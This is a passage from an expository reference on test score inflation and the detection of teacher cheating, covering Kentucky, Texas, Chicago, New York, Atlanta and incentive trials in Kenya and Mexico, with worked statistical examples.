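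In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a new state test, meant to measure skills similar to those in NAEP, and based rewards and sanctions for schools on it. *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

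Kentucky's NAEP reading score then rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Lauress Wise pointed out that the share of the weighted sample excluded because of disability or limited English had also risen, from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent. Excluding more weak readers would raise the average even if no pupil read any better, so the gain may not reflect real progress.

Wise checked this by using the state test, which all fourth-graders took, to estimate how the excluded pupils would have done on NAEP. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) says the gain was as large as NAEP had first reported. Although the state test had stakes attached and its early gains were suspect, it was still useful for correcting the audit test because it had scores for the pupils the audit had missed.

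### Texas and the question of content

In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's gains on NAEP.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 SD, depending on the racial group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 SD for white pupils and 0.15 SD for black and Hispanic pupils, similar to the national gains. Fourth-grade mathematics was the only clear success on NAEP, with gains of 0.25 to 0.43 SD over four years, well above the national gains. Gains on the state test were larger still.

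The two tests also disagreed about inequality. On NAEP, white fourth-graders were a full SD ahead of black fourth-graders in reading in 1998, slightly more than in 1994. On the state test the gap was shrinking quickly and was only about half as large. Klein and colleagues suspected that schools with many poor and minority pupils were doing more test preparation, but they also suggested a duller explanation. The state test may have been too easy for the strongest pupils. If many white pupils were already near the maximum score, black pupils would have seemed to catch up even without coaching. (The same ceiling would have held down the state's overall gains, so it cannot explain why those were so large.)

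Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on the outside mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation between school averages on these two tests was 0.02, although school averages on the three outside tests were strongly correlated with one another (0.71 to 0.88). We would expect this pattern if schools inflated their state test scores by very different amounts, but Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools that did not represent the state.

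Earlier that year, another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had praised Texas for its NAEP results. That team compared Texas with other states on NAEP, while Klein and colleagues compared NAEP with the state test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two reports as directly conflicting, but Texas pupils could have been doing better than similar pupils elsewhere even if the state test exaggerated how much they were improving.

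The state test followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP did not, so larger gains on the state test might mean that pupils had learned what Texas wanted them to learn. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, examined this possibility using results for individual questions on both tests. Differences in the skills tested and the question formats explained why fourth-graders had improved more on the state test, but not the trend for eighth-graders.

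The fourth-grade result does not rule out score inflation on the Texas test. It suggests that pupils improved most at the skills and formats that the test emphasised, which could come from following the curriculum or from coaching. Whether that counts as error depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure, as it did for the employer in Virginia. The eighth-grade result is harder to explain without inflation, because the extra gains remain after allowing for the differences that Jacob could measure.

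### Hundreds of comparisons at once

Studies of one state are vulnerable to sampling error. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, so a state's score can move by several hundredths of an SD just because different pupils were sampled. In *Two Watches*, Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) deal with this by analysing reading and mathematics results in grades 4 and 8 from all the states and Washington, DC, together, between 2009 and 2024. They exclude the change from 2019 to 2022, which spans three years and the pandemic, and every case where a state changed its test or passing standards. This leaves 628 pairs of two-year trends, 327 of them since 2015.

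Their model has two steps. Each state has a true trend on each test, which is the average trend on that test plus the state's own departure from the average:

true NAEP trend = average NAEP trend + state's departure on NAEP

true state-test trend = average state-test trend + state's departure on its own test

Each recorded trend is then the true trend plus random error. The true trend is the one the test would record without that error, so on a state test it can still include the effects of coaching. Reardon and colleagues know roughly how large the sampling errors are from the design of each test, so they can estimate the gap between the two averages and how strongly the departures from those averages are correlated.

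The average gap was 0.045 SD per two years over the whole period and 0.049 SD since 2015. In the later years, the average state's scores rose by 0.041 SD on its own tests and fell by 0.008 SD on NAEP. Reardon and colleagues note that two earlier studies found gaps of about 0.08 SD. Andrew Ho's covered 26 states between 2003 and 2005, and Jacob's covered four states in the 1990s. If a gap of 0.05 SD every two years continued for ten years, it would add up to 0.25 SD, about as much as small classes raised third-grade reading scores in a Tennessee experiment.

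The correlation between states' true trends on their own tests and on NAEP was 0.47 over the whole period and 0.61 since 2015. A state that improved unusually fast on its own test therefore tended to improve on NAEP too, but there were many exceptions.

These correlations are probably too low, because they were calculated as if the state trends contained almost no random error. Nearly every pupil takes the state test, so the trends have little sampling error, but they do have linking error. To put this year's test on the same scale as last year's, test-makers compare results on questions that appear in both, and a different choice of shared questions would have given a slightly different trend. Testing more pupils does not reduce this error. States do not publish estimates of it, so Reardon and colleagues tried a range of values. With the largest, the correlation since 2015 rose from 0.61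 to 0.87, while the average gap barely changed.

NAEP trends are much noisier. Their reliability, the share of variation reflecting real differences between states, was 0.49 over the whole period and 0.38 since 2015. The typical error in one state's two-year NAEP trend was 0.046 SD, about as large as the average gap. Averaging over hundreds of trends makes the gap clear, but an official who compared the two tests in one state over two years could easily miss inflation of ordinary size or see inflation where there was none. Comparisons like the one in Kentucky are convincing only when the state's gain is very large.

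Reardon and colleagues call the gap "bias" only in the sense that the state trend is a biased estimate of the NAEP trend, and they do not attribute all of it to inflation. Teachers are supposed to teach the state's curriculum, so some of the extra gain may be real learning of material that NAEP does not cover. The timing does not settle how much of the gap is inflation either. Theories of score inflation predict the biggest gaps soon after a new test arrives, while teachers are getting to know it. Many states changed tests between 2013 and 2015, but the gap was 0.040 SD in the next two years and 0.055 SD in the two after that.

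Falling effort on NAEP is a less likely explanation. Klein and colleagues point out that if pupils always try less hard on a test without stakes, this lowers every year's score but doesn't affect the trend. Effort would have to keep falling to produce a gap in every period. Nobody can rule that out from the scores alone, and effort on a test without stakes may well be unstable, but a steady nationwide decline over a decade would be odd.

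### Why a biased test can still improve the estimate

The state test is a poor substitute for NAEP if we take its trend at face value, but it becomes useful once we know how it usually relates to NAEP. The figures below are the typical errors (root mean squared errors) since 2015 for five ways of estimating a state's true NAEP trend.

| Estimate | Typical error (SD) |
|---|---|
| State-test trend as reported | 0.087 |
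| State-test trend minus the average gap | 0.072 |
| NAEP trend as reported | 0.046 |
| Prediction from the state-test trend | 0.025 |
| Prediction from both trends | 0.022 |

Subtracting the average gap helps only a little, because states differ far more in their state-test trends than in their true NAEP trends. Most of a state's departure from the average on its own test never appears on NAEP. The prediction therefore keeps only part of it:

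predicted NAEP trend = average NAEP trend + 0.22 × (state-test trend − average state-test trend)

Suppose a state reports a gain of 0.141 SD, 0.10 SD more than the average state. The formula keeps 0.022 of that difference and adds it to the average NAEP trend of −0.008, for a predicted NAEP gain of 0.014. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It introduces some bias for unusual states but makes the overall error much smaller.

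Comparing 0.025 with 0.046 overstates how well the state test does relative to NAEP, though. True NAEP trends differ so little between states that guessing the average for every state would be wrong by only about 0.032 SD, which is less than the error in the reported NAEP trend. If we shrink the reported NAEP trend in the same way, its typical error under the model's formulas is about 0.025, the same as for the prediction from the state test. A fairer conclusion is that the two tests are about equally informative about a state's true NAEP trend, and that using both is slightly better than using either alone.

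The prediction also depends on the relationship between the tests staying the same. Reardon and colleagues tested this by leaving out one two-year period at a time and predicting it from the others. Their predictions typically differed from the recorded NAEP trend by between 0.041 SD (for 2022–24) and 0.064 SD (for 2017–19), and part of that was NAEP's own sampling error. This seems accurate enough for filling in a year without NAEP. Using the prediction to evaluate a new reward scheme is much riskier, because the scheme may change how much teachers coach, which would change the relationship between the tests.

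### Putting the audit inside the rewarded test

An alternative is to mix audit questions into the rewarded test, a design Koretz calls a self-monitoring assessment. Ordinary questions keep the test's usual style, and audit questions cover the same material without that style's predictable features. For scientific notation, the ordinary question might again ask for the largest of four numbers, while the audit question asks pupils to write one of them out in full. A pupil who has learned only to look for the largest exponent will get the first question right and the second wrong.

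Mixing audit questions into the test deals with two of the objections to NAEP. Pupils do not know which questions are the audit ones, so they have the same reason to try on both kinds, and both kinds test the same standards. The audit questions may be harder, so a gap in a single year proves little. The evaluator has to check whether the gap grows over time, or is larger in schools under more pressure. Some of the audit questions must also cover standards that the test normally leaves out, so that the evaluator can detect reallocation as well as coaching.

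Audit questions also have weaknesses. Teachers will learn to predict them if the test-makers reuse the same style, and a teacher who corrects students' answer sheets after the test can correct the audit answers too. Using audit questions also requires the cooperation of the officials whose results are in question. At the forum Cech covered, Koretz said that state officials had often turned down requests to study their tests. Even in the 1991 study, one of the main districts withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

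## Finding falsified scores from their statistical traces

Answers that a teacher has altered tend to look different from unaltered ones, so an investigator who has every pupil's answer to every question can search for falsification without a second test. The investigator has more data than the evaluator facing World A and World B, who had only total scores, but must make an assumption about how the answers would have looked if nobody had interfered.

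Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, carried out such a search in Chicago's public schools. They had the answers that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave between 1993 and 2000 on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test with one reading section and three mathematics sections. They looked for scores that jumped and then fell back, and for improbable patterns of answers. They could not look for rubbed-out answers because they did not have the answer sheets.

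### A jump that does not last

Pupils keep much of what they learn, but they gain no knowledge when a teacher changes their answers. If a teacher falsifies a class's answers, the class should therefore make an unusually large gain this year and a small gain or a loss next year, unless next year's teachers cheat too. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same grade, subject and year. They did the same for those pupils' gains in the following year, and combined the two ranks:

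jump index = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

Suppose a class ranks at 0.98 this year and 0.05 next year. Its index is 0.96 + 0.90, or 1.86 out of a possible 2. If a good teacher had produced the same gain and the pupils then made an average gain, the index would be 1.21.

The Hechinger Report describes a suspicious case at an Ohio school, where students scored at the 67th percentile in mathematics as third-graders in 2005, the 97th as fourth-graders and the 49th as fifth-graders. Scores like these justify a closer look but don't prove falsification, since genuine gains can also fade.

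### What suspicious answers look like

Here is an invented class of six pupils answering eight questions, arranged from easiest to hardest.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | B | D | A | C | A | D | B | C | |
| Pupil 1 | B | A | A | D | **A** | **D** | **B** | **C** | 6 |
| Pupil 2 | C | D | B | C | **A** | **D** | **B** | **C** | 6 |
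| Pupil 3 | B | C | A | A | **A** | **D** | **B** | **C** | 6 |
| Pupil 4 | A | D | C | C | **A** | **D** | **B** | **C** | 6 |
| Pupil 5 | B | D | A | C | C | D | A | B | 5 |
| Pupil 6 | B | A | A | C | D | B | C | A | 3 |

Pupils 1 to 4 gave identical answers to the last four questions. If similar pupils elsewhere get each of those questions right 30 per cent of the time, the chance that one pupil would get all four right is about 1 in 120, and the chance that these four pupils would all do so is about 1 in 230 million.

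Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, using the pupil's background and scores in other years. They then searched each class for its least likely block of identical answers. This calculation treats pupils' answers as independent, which is wrong for children who share a teacher, so they used the probabilities only to rank classes.

They also ranked classes on three other measures. The first was how closely pupils' answers agreed over the whole test. The second was how much that agreement varied between questions, since a teacher who alters the answers to a few questions will produce near-unanimity on those and ordinary disagreement on the rest. The third was whether pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In the invented class, pupils 1 to 4 got all of the hard questions right but only half of the easy ones. Most pupils with six marks would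 have done better on the easy questions. The sum of the squares of a class's ranks on all four measures is an index of suspicious answers.

In one class, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. The class's average score rose by 1.7 grade equivalents, when a typical year's progress is about 1, and fell by 0.3 the next year. The few pupils who did not share those answers made ordinary gains.

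### Counting classes

A class can score high on either index by chance, but few honest classes should score high on both. Jacob and Levitt estimated how many would by using classes in the middle of the range on one index, where they expected little cheating. Among classes with middling answer patterns, 3.8 per cent were in the top 5 per cent for jumps. Among classes with middling jumps, 2.6 per cent were in the top 5 per cent for suspicious answers. If the two are unrelated in honest classes, multiplying these rates gives the share that should exceed both cut-offs by chance, about 1 class in 1,000. About 12 in 1,000 did. The excess, 1.1 per cent of classes, is their estimate of how common cheating is on any one section of the test.

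With looser cut-offs the estimate rose to up to 2.1 per cent. Between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classes cheated on at least one of the four sections. Jacob and Levitt summarise this as at least 4 to 5 per cent a year, or about 200 classes.

Loose cut-offs might give a sound estimate of the total number of classes that cheated, but they are a much worse basis for accusing any particular class. If we flag every class in the top 20 per cent on both indices, about 2.6 per cent of all classes would be flagged by chance, more than the 2.1 per cent estimated to have cheated, so most of the flagged classes would be innocent. With the strictest cut-offs, only about 1 in 12 flagged classes would be there by chance.

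Calling the estimate a minimum also assumes that jumps and odd answers are no more closely related among extreme honest classes than among middling ones. If something honest produced both, the estimate would be too high. For example, pupils whose teacher spent months on fractions might give unusually similar answers to fraction questions, but Jacob and Levitt found little sign that the suspicious questions were concentrated in one topic. They also shuffled pupils into imaginary classes and found no cheating there. This check is limited because shuffling also removes any honest similarity between pupils who were taught together.

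The following year's scores are better evidence. Among the tenth of classes with the largest reading gains, those with unsuspicious answers kept 81 per cent of their extra gain a year later, while those whose answers ranked in the most suspicious 1 per cent kept only 13 per cent.

### Missed cheats and false accusations

Jacob and Levitt tested the method by altering real answers. They imitated a naive cheat, who corrects a block of consecutive answers, and a careful one, who spreads the corrections out. They also imitated a good teacher, whose pupils improve on the easiest questions they had been getting wrong and keep most of the gain. The table gives the percentage of classes that the strictest cut-offs flagged.

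| Answers corrected | Naive cheat | Careful cheat | Good teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for a quarter of the class | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 for half the class | 54 | 34 | 3 |
| 9 for the whole class | 89 | 91 | 37 |

The method misses most small-scale cheating because class averages vary so much even when nobody cheats. A class that learned little may still show only an ordinary gain after its teacher corrects some answers. Good teachers are at serious risk of being wrongly suspected only if their pupils make gains so large that only about 1 class in 1,000 achieved them.

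Jacob and Levitt also left out some conduct that they could not distinguish from legitimate test-taking advice. In some classes, for example, almost every pupil ended the test with the same long run of one letter, which suggests that teachers had filled in the blanks or told pupils to do so. The method is also unlikely to detect extra time or coaching, because neither produces odd enough answers.

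Coaching can sometimes look like tampering, though. *Questionable Cheating Allegations*, by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardised testing, reports that Michigan officials accused 67 schools of tampering with answers and published the list before contacting any of them. The state later cleared 46, after educators showed that pupils' similar answers could have come from memorising textbook phrases, among other things.

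### How cheating responded to pressure

In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading. From 1997 it also required third- and sixth-graders to reach minimum scores to move up a grade. In classes one standard deviation below average, probation raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given section by about 0.65 percentage points, and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.43 points. These increases are large relative to the overall rate of 1.1 per cent. (The text of the 2003 version of Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* swaps the two increases, but its regression table supports the order given here.) Classes one standard deviation above average, which faced little risk under either policy, showed no significant change.

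The Chicago Reporter, describing an earlier draft of the research, says that suspected cheating in reading rose by 75 per cent in the first spring after probation began, but did not rise in mathematics, which did not count towards probation. Cheating also depended on opportunity. Third-grade teachers, who could give the test to their own pupils, were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat than others. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to alter two different tests.

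The rate of suspected cheating is error-prone, like the reports of bullying. Jacob and Levitt say that these errors mainly make their estimates less precise, but the errors probably also led them to underestimate how much pressure increased cheating, unless pressure made honest classes look more suspicious too. A method that misses half of the cheats will miss half of any increase in cheating, and more than half if the policy makes cheats more careful.

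Even so, falsification of this kind explains little of the citywide gain. If the new policies led an extra 0.5 per cent of classes to cheat in reading, and cheating raised scores in those classes by 2 grade equivalents, which is more than Jacob and Levitt observed, the city's average would rise by only 0.01 grade equivalents. With an extra 1 per cent of classes cheating, it would rise by 0.02. The Chicago Reporter gives their earlier estimate that cheating explained at most 10 per cent of the gains between 1993 and 1999.

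This limit applies only to cheating that the method can detect. Coaching is a bigger concern when evaluating the whole city's progress, because it can raise scores a little in almost every class. Falsification can inflate one class's scores by more than a year's progress, so it can be the bigger problem when judging a single teacher or school.

### A retest under supervision

In 2002 the Chicago school authority invited Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). They relied on the current year's gains and answers because the following year's scores did not exist yet. The authority retested 117 classes three to four weeks after the original test, using a different version. Its own staff ran the retest and guarded the answer sheets.

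Of the 117 classes, 51 had large gains and suspicious answers. Another 21 had suspicious answers but no unusual gains, possibly because a weak teacher was covering up poor results. Seventeen had large gains but ordinary answers, 24 were chosen at random, and four were included because of anonymous tips. Pupils typically gain about 15 points a year.

| Classes | Reading gain, 2001–02 | Change on retest | Mathematics gain, 2001–02 | Change on retest |
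|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random sample (both subjects pooled) | 14.5 | −2.3 | | |

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress in reading on the retest. The randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points, although their pupils also had no reason to try hard and the staff also told them that the retest would not affect them, so low effort cannot explain most of the loss. The other classes with large gains did not lose ground in reading, so the loss was not just a return to normal after a lucky day. The most suspicious classes lost 14 to 17 points more than these two groups. In mathematics they lost only about 7 points more than the other classes with large gains, partly because the authority retested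 all three sections even where only one had looked suspicious.

Classes with large gains and ordinary answers appear in the study as "good teachers". The retest is strong evidence that nobody had falsified these classes' answers. But it was another version of the same test, like the parallel form in the 1991 study of score inflation, so coached pupils could have done as well on it as on the original.

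In the retest, classes in the most extreme 1 per cent for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than others, after allowing for the other measures. Identical blocks of answers predicted an extra loss of only 3 or 4 points, though they look the most damning. A careful cheat can avoid altering consecutive questions but will still tend to correct the hard ones, because pupils get those wrong.

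The authority investigated 29 classes with especially large losses, checking their answer sheets for erasures. The authority fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to The Chicago Maroon. *To Catch a Cheat*, by Jacob and Levitt in Education Next, reports that a preliminary analysis of the 2003 results suggested that cheating had declined. Teachers may have stopped cheating or learned what the authority was looking for.

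The method could also protect honest teachers. The authority had previously aimed many of its retests at the classes with the largest gains. The Chicago Reporter describes a teacher whose class the authority retested three years in a row, confirming the high scores each time. The teacher's principal wrote an angry letter asking why the authority had not sent congratulations instead.

### Scores heaped at a pass mark

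Someone who falsifies a score only so that a pupil passes may need to add just a few points. That would hardly affect the class average, but it leaves a trace in the distribution of scores. New York's high school exit exams, the Regents, had a pass mark of 65. Teachers marked papers from their own schools and could re-score those that fell just short. On the algebra exam, 8,451 pupils in New York City scored exactly 65, while 7,145 scored from 61 to 64.

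To estimate how many scores teachers falsified, researchers fit a smooth curve to the number of pupils at each score well away from the pass mark. They extend the curve through the pass mark to predict how many pupils would have received each score there without falsification. If teachers raised failing scores to passes, there will be fewer pupils than predicted just below the pass mark and a similar excess at or just above it.

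We can roughly estimate the share of scores that teachers raised by assuming that equal numbers of pupils earned each score from 61 to 65, and that every raised score ended up at exactly 65. There were 15,596 pupils in this range, so about 3,119 should have received each score. The excess at 65 is then about 5,330, so teachers raised about 43 per cent of the scores that should have been between 61 and 64.

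Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff studied the Regents exams with the full method. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) reports a similar figure, with graders raising 40 per cent of the scores that fell just short of passing. The raised scores made up a much smaller share of all passes, roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the scores that counted towards a diploma, because most pupils who pass do not score close to the pass mark.

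Heaping distorts a pass rate much more than an average. If 5,330 pupils in a cohort of 100,000 each gained 2.5 points and passed as a result, the average would rise by 0.13 points, but the pass rate would rise by more than 5 percentage points. Average scores are therefore a safer measure than pass rates when an evaluator suspects this kind of falsification.

Investigators cannot tell from the size of the heap at 65 which pupils earned that score. They have to re-mark papers to find out, as they did in a chemistry case reported by CBS News. A teacher had reported that every pupil passed a Regents exam in 2000, but investigators found that 62 of the 63 papers were scored too high and that 16 pupils should have failed.

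New York later stopped teachers from re-scoring papers and moved marking out of pupils' own schools. According to the Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York*, the tampering soon appeared to end. Innocent explanations are therefore unlikely, because the effects of a quirk in the scoring scale or extra effort by borderline pupils should have continued after the markers changed.

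City & State's *Regents grade 'scrubbing' helped push students to graduation, study finds* (2016) reports that researchers found no evidence that teachers who inflated scores did so to raise their own pay or save their schools from closure. An evaluator who looked for falsification only where teachers were under pressure would have missed it here, because the stakes that mattered were those for pupils.

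### Atlanta, and what happened to the pupils

According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, principals and the school system in Atlanta pushed teachers hard to raise results, and teachers in a number of struggling schools systematically changed pupils' multiple-choice answers. Scanners can detect answers that have been erased and changed from wrong to right, and state officials uncovered the cheating by looking for classes with far more of these changes than the state average. In 2011 state investigators reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and named 178 teachers and principals.

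*Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?* argues that large scandals tend to arise when school and district leaders organise the cheating, and that explanations based on a few rogue teachers are inadequate. Organised cheating is hard to detect with the Chicago method, which ranks classes against others in the same city. If a third of classes cheated, they would no longer stand out, and the strictest cut-offs could never flag more than 5 per cent of classes on any section. Atlanta's investigators could instead compare the city's erasures with those in the rest of the state.

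A false score can also affect a pupil's later education. City & State reports that New York pupils with inflated scores were 27 per cent more likely to graduate from high school. Dee and colleagues estimated such effects by comparing how outcomes changed after the tampering ended for pupils near the pass mark and for other pupils. In the 2019 version of their study, they also found that an inflated score made pupils about 10 percentage points less likely to take advanced courses. They suggest that inflated scores helped pupils who might otherwise have dropped out, but harmed stronger pupils, who moved on without mastering the basic material.

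In *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes*, Sass, Apperson and Bueno (2015) found that Atlanta pupils whose answers had probably been altered went on to do worse in reading and English than comparable pupils. The results in mathematics were mixed, and there was little sign of an effect on attendance or behaviour. Teachers may have altered the answers of pupils who were already falling behind, which would make the harm look larger than it was. But a false pass can also hide that a child needs help, and a school that relies on the score has no reason to provide it.

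## Randomized trials that reward scores and measure learning separately

Chicago's probation policy covered the whole city, so researchers had to infer from indirect statistical evidence how much the pressure had distorted scores. In a randomized trial, they can reward scores in randomly chosen schools and use a second, unrewarded measure in all schools as an audit test. Comparing schools with and without the reward then gives an estimate of its effect on each measure. Some trials have found gains on both measures and others only on the rewarded score, and a simple economic model shows how each pattern can arise.

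### A teacher with two kinds of effort

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how to pay people who do several tasks when the employer can measure only some of the results. A bonus for the measured results draws effort towards them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time and energy, effort on the others may fall, and the employer may do best to pay no bonus. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) applies this reasoning to a teacher who can either teach well or do things that mainly raise test scores, such as drilling, coaching and perhaps cheating. Schools can also try to raise scores without changing the teaching. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) cite a finding that Virginia school districts served higher-calorie lunches on high-stakes test days.

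Suppose a teacher chooses an amount *a* of learning effort and an amount *b* of test-specific effort, neither of which can be negative:

learning = *a*

score = *a* + 3*b*

The school pays *w* for each point of the score, and the teacher chooses *a* and *b* to make the following as large as possible:

*a* + *w*(*a* + 3*b*) − *a*²/2 − *b*²/2 − *ab*/2

The first term is the teacher's satisfaction from pupils' learning, the second is the teacher's pay, and the rest represent how tiring the effort is. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more tiring than the last, and the *ab*/2 term makes each kind of effort more tiring when the teacher is also doing the other.

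An extra unit of learning effort is worth 1 + *w* to the teacher and costs *a* + *b*/2. An extra unit of test-specific effort is worth 3*w* and costs *b* + *a*/2. The teacher increases each kind of effort as long as an extra unit is worth more than it costs.

| Pay per point (*w*) | Learning (*a*) | Test-specific effort (*b*) | Score (*a* + 3*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
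| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 8.67 |

A small bonus makes the teacher work harder at teaching. At 0.2 per point, the first bit of coaching would earn 0.6 and take effort worth 0.6, so the teacher does not yet coach. Above that rate the teacher coaches, which makes teaching more tiring, and learning begins to fall. At 0.5, learning is back to its level with no bonus, although the score has quadrupled. An evaluator would record a gain of 3 points when the true gain is zero. In a pilot that paid 0.2, the score would have matched learning exactly, so checking the test there would not have revealed the error at 0.5.

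Two maxims describe this danger. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Under Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, the more heavily people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt both the indicator and the activity it is meant to monitor. The example is consistent with both maxims at 0.5 but with neither at 0.2, so they are safer to treat as warnings than as laws.

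The results also depend on the teacher and the test. A teacher with a lot of spare time may be able to coach without teaching any less. If we drop the *ab*/2 term to represent this, a bonus of 0.5 raises learning from 1 to 1.5 and the score from 1 to 6, so the recorded gain is ten times the true one. A reward scheme can therefore be worth having even if the scores it rewards are a very poor measure of how well it works.

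If we keep the *ab*/2 term but use a test that is harder to coach for, so that a unit of test-specific effort adds 1 point to the score instead of 3, the teacher does no coaching at 0.5. Learning and the score both rise to 1.5.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman give two reasons why bonuses might do more good than harm in India. First, teachers there were doing little to begin with. A national study had found a quarter of them absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. Second, preparing for exams is such a large part of Indian schooling that it may not differ much from ordinary good teaching. If so, *b* in the example would also produce some learning.

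### Kenya: most of the gain was in the formula

In 1998 International Child Support, a Dutch charity, offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools chosen at random from 100 in western Kenya. The prizes went to whole schools, for high or improved scores on the annual government exams in grades 4 to 8. They ranged from bed linen to a suit, and were worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a teacher's monthly salary. Of the 50 schools, 24 won prizes. The charity also gave pupils in all 100 schools its own free exams, which did not count towards the prizes.

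The programme ran for two years. By the second year, when teachers had seen how it worked, Glewwe and colleagues found these effects:

| Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Score on the formula used to award prizes | 0.22 |
| Government exam, among pupils who took it | 0.14 |
| Charity's exam | −0.02 |

About two-thirds of the gain on the formula came from getting more pupils to take the exam. To discourage teachers from keeping weak pupils away, the charity had assigned each absent pupil 15 out of 100 in six subjects and 0 in English, an average of about 13. Pupils who took the exam averaged 38, so a school gained about 25 points for each typical pupil it persuaded to take it.

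Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which added about 1.8 points to the average school's result (7 per cent of 25). Scores rose by about 1.7 points among the 59 per cent of pupils who took the exam, which added another 1.0. Higher participation therefore accounts for 64 per cent of the 2.8-point gain.

The dropout rate did not change, so the extra exam-takers were already enrolled and would otherwise have skipped the exam, which cost their families about 2 dollars. They learned nothing by taking the exam. This formula gave absent pupils a mark unrelated to what they knew, which turned the selection problem that missing pupils usually cause into measurement error.

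The other third of the gain came from higher exam scores. A change in who took the exam probably does not explain them, since pupils who missed it had similar earlier results, relative to their schoolmates, in both groups. The charity's exams are the main evidence on whether the higher scores reflected learning. In the first year they were multiple-choice, like the government's, and the estimated effect on each was about 0.05 SD. In the second year the charity switched to mostly fill-in-the-blank questions, and the estimates diverged.

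One explanation is that pupils had learned how to take multiple-choice tests. Teachers in extra preparation sessions told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, since a guess may be right. The charity's second-year English exam allowed a direct check because it had both multiple-choice and fill-in questions. On the harder questions, the programme raised the chance of a correct answer by a statistically significant 3.6 percentage points for multiple-choice questions and by an insignificant 2.2 points for fill-in questions. We would expect this if teachers had taught pupils to guess, but the exam had only four hard multiple-choice questions, compared with 70 fill-in ones.

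The difference between the two exams is also less certain than it looks in the table. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on the charity's exam runs from about −0.14 to 0.11 SD, so it does not exclude a modest gain in learning. Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the exams is not statistically significant. They base their case that the gains were narrow on several weak pieces of evidence that all point in the same direction.

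Teachers' behaviour is part of that evidence. Schools in the programme held more preparation sessions, but teachers came to work no more often than before, and observers found no change in how they taught. When researchers asked teachers about the programme, 75 per cent said they had set more homework because of it, but pupils in the two groups of schools reported the same amount. An evaluator who had only the teachers' answers would have recorded an improvement in teaching that the pupils' reports did not support.

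Falsification seems to have been rare. In the first year, teachers at one school in the programme colluded with the outside monitors to help pupils cheat, and the charity disqualified the school. Elsewhere, the method that Jacob and Levitt used in Chicago flagged few suspicious answers, and the programme had a similar effect on the national leaving exam, which was much more strictly supervised.

A year after the prizes ended, the effect on the formula score had almost vanished, and participation was no longer higher in programme schools. The effect on government exam scores was 0.08 SD, too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the earlier 0.14. Glewwe and colleagues note that gains from other programmes in the same part of Kenya had lasted. Muralidharan and Sundararaman reply that the effects of almost all education programmes fade when the programmes stop, so fading is poor evidence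 that the original gains did not reflect real learning. The exam estimate is too imprecise to give either side much support. The fall in participation is clearer, and it confirms that teachers had been responding to the formula.

### Mexico: copying and the correction for it

The Mexican trial described at the start of this reference paid pupils as well as teachers, and pupils could raise their scores by copying. Behrman and colleagues checked for copying with a method developed by George Wesolowsky. It estimates each pupil's chance of answering each question correctly from the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty, and it treats all wrong answers as equally likely. It then compares every pair of pupils in a grade and flags pairs with too many answers in common.

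Suppose two pupils each have a 40 per cent chance of answering a four-option question correctly, and a 20 per cent chance of picking each wrong option. They will both be right 16 per cent of the time and pick the same wrong option 12 per cent of the time, so they should agree on 28 per cent of questions. On a 50-question test, we would expect 14 matching answers, give or take about 3, so 35 matches would be very hard to explain by chance.

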